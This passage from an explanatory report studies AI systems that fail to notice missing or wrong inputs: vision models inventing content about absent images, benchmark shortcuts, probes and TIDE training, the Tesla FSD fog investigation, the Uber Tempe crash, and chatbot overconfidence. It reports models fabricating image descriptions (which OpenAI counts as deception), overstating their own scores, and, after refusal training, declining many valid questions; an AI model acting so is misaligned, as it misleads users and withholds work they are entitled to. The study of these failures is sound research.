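Gemini 3 Pro's scores are well below the reported averages. They also conflict with Asadi and colleagues' claim that, for every pair of model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the improvement from adding them. On MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points when they were added. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may reflect separate runs, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

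The mirage score also doesn't correct for lucky guesses. With five options per question, random guessing gets 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's MicroVQA results lowers its mirage score from 71% to about 57%. The problem is worse for VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, because the study used its yes/no questions, and random guessing gets half of those right.

Even after this correction, the models scored far above chance. Some questions contain a case history that points to the answer, and others have wrong options that are easy to rule out. Some of the questions may also have been in the models' training data. Just naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to particular tests.

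These runs are weaker evidence than Phantom-0 about whether models notice a missing image, because the prompts for the multiple-choice benchmarks required the model to select exactly one answer. A person given that instruction would guess too. The runs measure how much of each benchmark a system can answer without seeing anything.

### A text-only model that outscored radiologists

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5, a small language model with 3 billion parameters that can't process images, on 100,000 of the public questions with the X-rays removed. On test questions it had not seen, it scored higher than every frontier model in the comparison (frontier models are the most capable ones available) and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

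The model is unlikely to have memorised the ReXVQA test, because it was released about nine months before the test came out. It must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. To take an invented example, if the most specific option were usually correct, a model could learn to pick it without knowing anything about lungs. Keeping the test questions private doesn't prevent this, since new questions written in the same way contain the same patterns.

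The radiologists presumably had no such practice, so the result is weak evidence about their skill. It shows that a high ReXVQA score alone is not evidence that a system can read an X-ray, but not that the frontier models ignored the X-rays. A system's explanations aren't sufficient evidence either, because the small model also wrote some that Asadi and colleagues found indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

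One proposed remedy is a procedure called B-Clean. Researchers first test all the models they want to compare on a benchmark's questions without the images. They discard every question that at least one model got right, and compare the models with images on the remaining questions. For GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this removed 77% of the questions in MicroVQA and about three quarters of those in both MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro. The ranking of the models changed on two of the three benchmarks.

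The three quarters of questions that B-Clean removed were not necessarily all flawed, because it also removes sound questions that a model guesses correctly by chance. If three models guessed independently at random on a five-option test where every question required its image, the chance that at least one would get a given question right is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half of a perfect test. It also lowers scores by keeping only the questions that every model guessed wrong. GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing. Asadi and colleagues therefore recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

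### Why an instruction to guess lowers the score

Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need an image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues tried this with GPT-5.1 and compared its accuracy with that under the ordinary prompt, also without images. On all three benchmarks, the model was less accurate when told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the ordinary prompt in 23 subjects and worse in 5, with 2 ties, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

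They suggest that the model has two modes of answering. When it treats its answer as a guess, it reasons cautiously from the question's text. Otherwise it answers as though it had an image, using hidden patterns learned from questions with images.

This is possible, but the added instruction changed several things at once. It asked the model to write down its reason, contradicted the earlier instruction to answer from the image, and made the prompt less like the benchmark prompts the model has probably seen before. That last change could matter a good deal if naming a benchmark can raise accuracy. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to try many wordings, including some that ask for a guess when the image is present. The evidence so far comes from one model and one wording, and Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that their account of the mechanism is an inference. This evidence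 is too weak to conclude that there are two modes, but designers who rely on the instruction will probably miss some questions that models can answer without the image.

### Does the question itself imply a picture?

A question about "this chest X-ray" assumes that an X-ray was supplied, and a cooperative reader may go along with that assumption. If so, mirages could reflect obedience to the prompt more than a failure to notice that the image is missing.

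Wording has a large effect on mirage rates. Asadi and colleagues observed fewer mirages in the companies' chat apps than when they sent questions directly to the models through the API. Adding a line that listed one attachment raised the apps' rates to similar levels. Ahmed and colleagues found that an instruction to answer directly doubled one model's mirage rate on blank and wrong images, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

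OpenAI has published a similar comparison, using questions about charts with the charts removed. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of them when the prompt set strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, and 54% when the requirements were lenient. OpenAI's explanation is that the model put following instructions ahead of abstaining. (It classes these answers as deception, though a model can attempt an answer without any intention to mislead.)

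But wording can't fully explain the results. GPT-5.2 still answered more than half of the questions under lenient requirements, and GPT-5.1 answered about 34% whether the prompt was strict or lenient. Training matters too. For GPT-5, OpenAI removed images and other important content from some training tasks and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives a deception rate on the missing-chart test of 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version, compared with 87% for its predecessor, o3. The rate's later rise in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 suggests that this kind of progress is easy to lose, although OpenAI may have changed the test in between.

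A prompt that implies a picture is better seen as pressure on the model to describe one than as an excuse for doing so. The absence of image tokens is information about the input, and a model that is aware of it in the functional sense should use it even when the prompt's wording suggests an image is present. A person might also assume at first that a photograph was coming, but would be unlikely to report a car's number plate without having seen it.

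### What the activations reveal

A model could also ignore a picture that it has, and its answer alone wouldn't reveal this. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in the activations (the numbers a network computes internally while it processes an input) of two open models. They asked each question with and without its image. They labelled the response with the image "mirage-like" if both responses gave the same answer in similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model said it couldn't answer without the image.

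They also reworded each question four times and looked for cases where the rewording alone changed the label. The two members of each such pair share an image and have almost the same question, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic alone. On pairs from three benchmarks combined, linear probes identified the label 72% of the time for the smaller model and 61% for the larger one, where chance is 50%. Probes that used the difference between the two members of a pair reached 92% and 77%.

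So the activations contain some information about whether the image affected the answer, though, as with the overlapping circles, an outside classifier was needed to extract it. The labels are also only a proxy for whether the image had an effect, because a model that relies on the image and one that guesses from the text may give the same answer in similar words.

Ben-Levi and colleagues propose two kinds of mirage. In one, the model answers from patterns in the text. In the other, it forms an internal representation of a picture that isn't there and answers from that, which would be a failure of reality monitoring. Their probes worked best on VQA-RAD, whose questions contain few verbal clues, and this fits the second kind. But they found no trace of the signal in the image encoder or the projection layer, so any internal picture would have to form in the language model. They leave to future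 work whether changing the activations the probes read would change the answers.

### Newer models and outside detectors

Newer models still have this problem. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K3, on questions from ten fields. Each question came with its correct image, a wrong image from the same field, a wrong image from another field, or a blank one. The paper's "mirage rate" is the share of all inputs on which a model answered despite a blank or wrong image. A quarter of the inputs had the correct image, so a model that never declines scores 75%. The models' rates ranged from 57.3% to 75%, which means that even the best model answered about 76% of the time when the image was blank or wrong.

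Anthropic reports much better figures for recent models, but they come from a broader test. Anthropic counts invented content about missing inputs as "input hallucinations". According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, this category also includes claims to have tools that nobody provided. On prompts that refer to missing context, Anthropic gives honesty scores of 91.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 93.8% for Mythos. The missing context need not be an image, so these scores don't contradict the high mirage rates.

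Miah and colleagues also built a detector to control whether the system releases an answer. It uses CLIP to compare the question with patches of the image at each stage of encoding. When the image is related to the question, the best-matching patches tend to fit the question better in the later stages. When the image is unrelated, the match changes little. The detector alone lowered the mirage rate to 7.5%, or about 10% of the blank and wrong images, and correctly classified 83.5% of inputs as related, unrelated or blank. Combining it with other signals, including the model's own classification of the image, lowered the rate to 5.9–7.2% and added only about 6% to the running time.

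Ordinary software can detect a missing image by checking for an attachment, so no separate detector is needed. It is harder to catch an image of the right kind that belongs to someone else, such as another patient's X-ray. With a detector, the system as a whole can detect the mismatch and act on it, even if the language model inside it never does.

### Training models to decline

Ahmed and colleagues tried to change the models themselves. They trace mirages to the standard way of training, which rewards a model for predicting the right answer. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best possible model that ignores images does worse in training than the best model that uses them by

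H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

where H is the uncertainty about the answer and I is the information that the image adds once the question is known. If 90% of the answers to a type of yes/no question are "yes", the uncertainty is only about 0.47 bits before anyone looks at the image, compared with 1 bit for an even split. The image can't add more than that, so a model has little to gain from looking. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, which means that nothing in training discourages a model from inventing one.

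The TIDE method has two stages. The first trains the projection layer to match each question with its correct image rather than with several wrong ones. The second trains the language model on 3,000 questions, each paired in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same field and a wrong image from another field. The model should answer when shown the correct image and decline in the other three cases.

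On 1,000 new questions, the mirage rate for blank and wrong images fell in all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models. Depending on the model, it was between 45.0% and 88.2% before training and between 2.9% and 18.1% after. Human checks suggest that the automated judge overestimated the rates both before and after training. On a separate benchmark built differently, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% and accuracy hardly changed. All of these tests supplied some image, whereas Phantom-0 supplies none.

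The drawback is that models also decline some questions they could have answered. In four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random starting point, false refusals ranged from 3.5% to 25%. In one run, another model, InternVL3-8B, refused 44.3% of valid questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

A model can avoid mirages just by declining more often, so d′ is useful here. In the table, declining to answer counts as a hit when the image is invalid and as a false alarm when it is valid. The rates are averages for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose false refusals rose from 2.6% to 14.8%.

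| Image supplied | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

These d′ values are rough, partly because a model could also avoid a mirage by describing what the wrong image showed, but the differences between the rows are large. The model became far better at recognising a blank image. For wrong images from the same field, it seems to have become more likely to decline without getting better at telling them from the right ones. Declining a black rectangle takes very little understanding of the question, whereas noticing that a chest X-ray is the wrong one requires comparing the image closely with the question.

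Simpler remedies hurt performance on valid questions more. In a smaller comparison on the same model, telling it to abstain when the image didn't support the question cut the mirage rate to 7%, but the model then refused 38% of valid questions. Asking it to classify the image first lowered the mirage rate to 0.8% but raised false refusals to 71.4%. Outside detectors could match TIDE's mirage rate on this model, but fewer questions about valid images were then answered correctly.

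The choice of training examples mattered most. When Ahmed and colleagues trained the model only on questions with their correct images, its mirage rate rose from 44.7% to 96.4%, as their theory implies. Adding blank images to the training data eliminated mirages for blank images, but the model still answered over 90% of the questions paired with wrong images. Training it to refuse unanswerable text questions didn't help either, and its mirage rate was 77.3%. A model can evidently learn to refuse unanswerable questions without learning to check whether it has the right image.

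## Driving systems that must notice when they cannot see

Driver-assistance software faces a harder version of the missing-image problem, because its cameras always supply an image. In thick fog, that image is grey and shows very little of the road. The software has to recognise early enough to slow down that it could be missing a car ahead.

Much of the public evidence on how this goes wrong comes from an investigation by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. The software steers, accelerates and brakes, but despite its name, a person in the driver's seat has to supervise it.

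### The NHTSA investigation

NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after four reports of crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of poor visibility with FSD engaged. NHTSA listed sun glare, fog and airborne dust among the causes of the poor visibility. One car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another crash reportedly injured someone.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. The agency takes this step when its findings suggest that a safety problem may be real and significant, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. By then it was examining nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another, and planned to look at six more recent incidents. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002 in the first phase, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions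 in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

Tesla used both cameras and radar until mid-2021, when it began switching to cameras alone. Other makers of autonomous vehicles add lidar, which measures distances with laser light (Newsday, 2026). With the switch to cameras alone, Tesla introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to warn the driver when the cameras' view has deteriorated.

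NHTSA is concerned that both the original system and a later update fail to properly detect when the cameras' view is impaired and warn the driver. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

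Tesla started work on the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted a report on the fatal crash of seven months earlier. It told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. "Affected" needn't mean "prevented", and the statement suggests that the update would have made no difference to the other six.

NHTSA also cites Tesla's public claim in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The technique could help with glare if ordinary image processing discards detail that the raw sensor readings contain. It is less likely to help in fog, because fog scatters much of the light from a hidden car before it reaches the lens. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports Tesla's standing argument about FSD in general, which is that it has repeatedly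 told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

We can't use these nine crashes to estimate how often the software fails. NHTSA started from crashes, so its sample leaves out every occasion when the software detected fog and the driver took over safely. NHTSA also believes crashes could have been under-reported, because Tesla said limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying relevant crashes consistently.

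The investigation is still open, as far as public documents show. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due on 12 August. It later extended the deadline for eight of them to 23 September in its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as under way. The public may not learn much from Tesla's answers. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the case were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.

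Tesla has released newer software, version 15 of FSD, which adapts better to bad weather, according to the Turkish newspaper Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* reports that Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in a measure of critical interventions but hasn't disclosed the absolute figures. Version 15 also monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles. None of this shows whether the car has become better at detecting a degraded view.

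### What the car has to do, and how quickly

In its July letter, NHTSA asks how long after its view becomes obscured the software recognises the problem, how long it then takes to decide whether to stay engaged, how soon it alerts the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks which conditions the software can't recognise.

The software has to recognise fog and also estimate what the fog may be hiding. If it detects no car ahead, the road may be empty, or there may be a car that the cameras can't pick up. To weigh that result correctly, the software needs an estimate of how far ahead it would detect a stationary car in the present conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for detection distances in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

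This distance determines a safe speed. To stop, a car needs

distance = v × t + v² / (2a),

where v is its speed, t is the delay before it starts to brake, and a is how quickly it loses speed. Suppose the delay is 1.5 seconds and the car brakes firmly, at 7 metres per second squared. At 65 mph (29 metres per second), it needs about 104 metres. If the software can detect a stationary car only 60 metres ahead, the car has to be going no faster than about 45 mph to stop in time. If the software leaves the braking to the driver, and the handover adds two seconds, the limit falls to about 30 mph.

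At 65 mph, a car travels 29 metres in one second, and most drivers alerted one second before a crash would barely have begun to react. The car should therefore slow down as soon as its view gets worse, before there is any sign of an obstacle. NHTSA asks Tesla whether FSD brakes or slows the car before it disengages.

The delay also depends on the driver. According to NHTSA, drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that their cars had entered conditions FSD couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested how the changes affected drivers' ability to respond. A driverless car has to slow down or stop by itself. NHTSA raised the problem of poor visibility before Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla gets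 new information request from NHTSA on Robotaxi rollout*.

### How software can detect a poor view

NHTSA's definition of reduced visibility covers only conditions that the vehicle can't correct by means such as wiping away rain, turning on headlights in the dark, or adjusting a camera's exposure to bright light.

The simplest way for the software to detect a problem is to check its sensors. It can test whether a camera image is sharp, whether part of it is black or overexposed, and whether it has stopped changing. These checks work well for a dirty lens or a broken cable, but they are less reliable in fog, because the camera is working properly. Low contrast can indicate fog, but an empty road under a grey sky also has little contrast.

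A sensor check can also miss a problem in fine weather. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot, an older driver-assistance system, hit the side of a lorry in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. Tesla said the cameras had failed to distinguish the white trailer from the bright sky, Teslarati reported. Even then, NHTSA was already asking Tesla how its software determined that sensor input was "compromised or degraded".

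Comparing different kinds of sensor is more effective. Radar passes through fog much better than visible light, so if the radar detects a car where the camera shows nothing, that is evidence both that a car is there and that the camera has failed. Cameras are much less useful for checking each other, because the same fog can obscure all their views. Tesla gave NHTSA a document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency calls particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone. The title is only weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded.

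Software can also estimate how uncertain its interpretation of the picture is. A network that detects objects usually gives each detection a confidence score, and falling scores can indicate that the view is getting worse. Developers can also train several networks on the same task and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. But a car that a network doesn't detect gets no score, and several networks may agree because they all missed it. This could explain why FSD raised no alarm when it failed to detect some of the vehicles ahead, though NHTSA's documents don't establish the cause.

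A third method, called out-of-distribution detection, looks for unfamiliar input. The software compares the activations produced by the current picture with those produced by its training pictures, and raises an alarm if they differ a lot. This can catch conditions that nobody planned for, such as volcanic ash. But it can also raise an alarm when visibility is good, for example at an oddly shaped lorry in bright sunshine. And it can miss fog once developers have added thousands of foggy pictures to the training data, because fog is then no longer unfamiliar, even though a car in the fog may be just as hard to detect.

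Developers can instead train a classifier directly on examples of good and bad views. Tesla seems to have done something similar, since NHTSA asks about the training data for two Tesla systems, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, including how many examples contain fog, glare or dust. Such a classifier can still fail on conditions that were rare in its training data, or on pictures that people labelled inconsistently.

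### Missed fog and false alarms

With any of these methods, developers have to decide how strong the evidence must be before the software raises an alarm. Suppose a detector checks the view once a minute, and the view is bad in 100 out of 20,000 minutes of driving. If the detector catches 95% of the bad minutes and gives a false alarm in 1% of the good ones, its d′ is about 4, which is excellent by the standards of most psychology experiments. Yet the driver gets 95 correct alerts and 199 false ones, and may well start to ignore them because about two in three are false.

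The developers could raise the threshold until only 0.1% of the good minutes set off an alarm, which would reduce the false alarms to about 20. But if d′ stays the same, the detector would catch only about 81 of the bad minutes and miss about 19 instead of 5.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for the numbers needed to measure this trade-off: the counts of correct alarms, misses, false alarms and correct non-alarms, along with the thresholds. It has also asked about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility. Good answers would show whether an update made the detector more sensitive or only changed how readily it raised an alarm.

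### The Tempe crash

A car can have working sensors and still fail to use signs that its software is uncertain. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

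| Seconds before impact | What the software classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Other | Nowhere (stationary) |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately nowhere and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Nowhere, but partly in the car's path |
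| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

At the first detection, the car was roughly 110 metres away from her and travelling at about 44 mph. Under the same assumptions as before, it could have stopped in about 57 metres. But the software didn't predict that she would cross in front of the car.

The software normally predicted an object's path from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. Each time it reclassified the woman, it therefore treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It treated "other" objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would continue along their lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design didn't account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

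The changing classifications were evidence that the software had failed to identify something near the car's path. A person who couldn't tell whether a shape ahead was a car or a bicycle would probably slow down before working out which it was. Uber's software had the information it needed to do the same, but no rule that used it. In Nelson's terms, the software lacked both monitoring and control.

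When the software determined that a collision was likely, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent false alarms from causing unnecessary hard braking. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would slow the car gradually and sound an alert, which in this case came 0.2 seconds before impact.

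Uber relied on a safety operator to intervene, but she had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and supervision of its operators. Even so, a person who rarely has to intervene is a poor safeguard when the software warns them too late.

### Written limits and detected limits

A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is built for, which can include types of road, places, speeds, times of day and weather. For example, Land Line reports that Mercedes' Drive Pilot, which is more automated than FSD, is authorised only on certain roads in California and Nevada.

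Even when engineers have written down such a limit, the car may not be able to tell when it has crossed it. The car can check geographical limits by comparing its position with a map, but weather limits are harder to check. A company can keep its driverless cars in the depot when the forecast is bad, but a forecast won't reliably predict a patch of fog in a dip or the glare at the end of a tunnel. The car has to detect these conditions itself, often using the same cameras that they impair. It is aware of the limit in the functional sense only if it can detect them.

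Detecting when a car reaches its operating limits doesn't help if the engineers have misunderstood what happens within those limits. The Uber car was on an established test route in dry weather, so even a perfect fog detector would have made no difference. The engineers should have expected people to sometimes cross the road there away from a crosswalk.

Tesla has publicly described FSD as having very few limits. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also posted that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions". NHTSA has asked whether these statements match what FSD was designed to do and what it has done in tests. If FSD has no firm weather limit, safety in fog depends even more on the software detecting poor visibility and on the driver.

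### How people judge speed in fog

Drivers generally notice fog, but they can misjudge their speed in it. Snowden, Stimpson and Ruddle (1998), in *Speed perception fogs up as visibility drops*, found that people trying to keep to a set speed in a driving simulator drove faster as the scene became foggier. Low contrast seems to have made the scene appear to move more slowly.

Pretto, Bresciani and colleagues later showed in *Foggy perception slows us down* (2012) that the effect depends on how the fog is simulated. They confirmed that people underestimate speed when contrast is equally low at all distances. But real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones, and when the researchers simulated this, people overestimated their speed and slowed down.

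This error makes driving safer, but it doesn't help a driver judge how far she can see or how much to slow down. With the stopping distances above, a driver who slows from 65 to 55 mph still needs about 80 metres to stop, which is too far if she can see only 60. Software with a reliable estimate of its own detection distance could choose a better speed than she does.

A driver supervising FSD must also judge how well the cameras can see. Sunglasses or a visor may protect her from glare that overwhelms a camera, so the road can look clear to her when the software can barely detect anything on it. Unless the car alerts her or starts to drive oddly, she may have no way of knowing this.

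## Confidence judgements by models and people on the same tasks

Like a driver supervising FSD, someone who asks a chatbot a factual question depends on the system to indicate when it is likely to be wrong, because she often can't see how good the evidence behind the answer is. Decades of research have found that people tend to be overconfident too, so overconfidence alone doesn't make a chatbot worse than a person. A fair comparison has to give both the same questions.

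In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) compared confidence judgements by chatbots and people on five tasks between November 2023 and March 2025. They used the best free version of each chatbot available at the time, from ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models now have successors.

### Five tasks

In the first task, 502 people predicted the winners of American football games, in weekly groups of about 50, while ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard made their predictions once a week. In the second, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra did the same 15 times each.

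The other three tasks also tested whether participants learned anything about their performance from doing the task. Participants first did a short practice round in which they were told the correct answers, then predicted their score in the main round. In the main round they got no feedback and rated their confidence in each answer. Afterwards, they estimated how many they had got right.

- **Sketches:** 164 people guessed what 20 quick drawings depicted. Two models did so 30 times each.
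- **Trivia:** 110 people answered 22 questions with two options, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. Four models did so 100 times each.
- **University life:** 110 people answered 30 two-option questions about an unnamed university, for example whether its women's basketball team had better grades than its men's team. Four models again did so 100 times each.

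The table gives average scores. The last two columns show how far, on average, the estimates were from the true score, whether too high or too low.

| Task | Who answered | Predicted | Right | Estimated afterwards | Average miss before | Average miss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
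| Trivia (22) | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| University life (30) | People | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| | Gemini Flash 2.0 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
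| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

### The sketches

On average, Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, and it recognised none in 11 of its 30 runs, yet afterwards it estimated that it had recognised 14. Its prediction of 10 before the main round was also odd, because if it had done as badly on the five practice sketches, it had just been shown that most or all of its guesses were wrong.

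ChatGPT-4 recognised as many sketches as people did, and before the main round its predictions of its score were more accurate than theirs. Afterwards, its estimates rose by almost three sketches, which made them less accurate. People's estimates became more accurate without any feedback.

Cash and colleagues explain the difference with the psychologist Asher Koriat's account of confidence. People can base their confidence on features of the task, the conditions under which they did it, and their experience of doing it, such as how easily a word came to mind. Cash and colleagues presume that chatbots lack cues from experience because they have no feelings. But a cue can be useful without being felt. A model computes a probability for every word it writes, and a low probability could lower its confidence as a sense of struggling lowers a person's, provided the model could still use that probability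 when asked for its score.

Gemini tended to give higher confidence ratings to the few sketches it guessed correctly. Its ratings had an AUROC of 0.74, close to the 0.79 for people, though this estimate is rough because only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right. The ratings were fairly sensitive to whether a guess was right but poorly calibrated, because nearly all of them were far too high.

### Do only people adjust?

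*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel's article from Carnegie Mellon University, where Cash and colleagues did the research, reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The table doesn't support this as a general rule, because people clearly improved only on the sketches. On university life, their improvement was small enough to be chance. On trivia, they didn't improve at all, and their final estimate was below the 11 correct answers they could have expected from tossing a coin.

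The models' results also varied. In ten comparisons of a model's estimates before and after, the estimates got worse in six, didn't change in one and improved in three. Sonnet improved on trivia, and Haiku improved on both trivia and university life. ChatGPT and Gemini never improved. The paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don’t Realize It*, makes a more qualified claim than the university's article. It says that models "often" fail to adjust, and singles out ChatGPT and Gemini.

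Debates between language models provide some evidence of the same weakness. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Prasad and Nguyen in which two models debated each other and reported how likely they were to win. The models began overconfident and became more certain as the debate went on. Sometimes their estimates were too high for both to be right, as they would be, for example, if each model put its chances at 75%.

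Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the before-and-after test with 2026 models. The finding that models fail to adjust their confidence therefore covers ChatGPT and Gemini only up to early 2025, and it may not hold for current versions.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Models did better on Cash and colleagues' measure of whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. This table gives the AUROC for each task, with all the answers from each group or model pooled.

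| Task | People | ChatGPT | Bard or Gemini | Claude Sonnet | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | – | – |
| Oscars | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.58 | – | – |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 | – | – |
| Trivia | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| University life | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

The model was significantly better than people in five of the 14 comparisons: ChatGPT on the Oscars, three models on trivia, and Gemini on university life. People weren't significantly better in any of the 14. But most of these values are poor for both models and people, and there are several reasons not to conclude much from the differences.

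AUROC favours whoever is better at the task. On trivia, people got only 52% right, barely above chance, while Sonnet got 73%. Pooling different people's confidence ratings also puts people at a disadvantage, because one person's 70% may mean the same as another's 90%. When Cash and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each person, the average for football rose from 0.52 to 0.62, the same as Bard's and almost the same as ChatGPT's. These separate figures are less reliable, though, because each person made few predictions.

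The small number of questions is a more serious problem. Liu and colleagues warn that studies in which models beat people at confidence judgements tend to use fewer than 50 items. ChatGPT's 135 Oscar predictions covered the same nine categories 15 times. If its most confident picks won by luck, asking again would only repeat that luck. Gemini's trivia result has the same weakness. Its score varied by only about one question from run to run, less than half as much as it would have if the model had guessed afresh each time. Its 2,200 answers are therefore much closer to 22 pieces of evidence than to 2,200.

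In other comparisons, models have done about as well as people. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) found that both models and experts were right more often when they were more confident. The paper calls this calibration, but it ranked the models' confidence instead of expressing it as percentages, so the models' result is evidence of sensitivity rather than calibration. Apart from the test with AI-generated portraits, comparisons with current models are rare.

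### M-ratios for language models

Researchers need the M-ratio to measure how well a model judges its own answers relative to its skill at the task. Calculating it requires tasks with two options and many trials. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran such tasks on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508, with 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. The models had to decide whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether a "the" had been removed from it. They rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale.

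Every M-ratio was between 0.5 and 1, so the confidence ratings carried much but not all of the available information. On the speech-versus-writing task, GPT-5's M-ratio was above 0.7, 0.21 higher than DeepSeek's. On the positive-versus-negative task, Mistral's was 0.20 higher than DeepSeek's. On the missing "the" task, GPT-5 performed much better than the other two models, with a d′ more than twice that of either, but its lead in M-ratio was too small to be sure that it was better in practice at judging its own answers.

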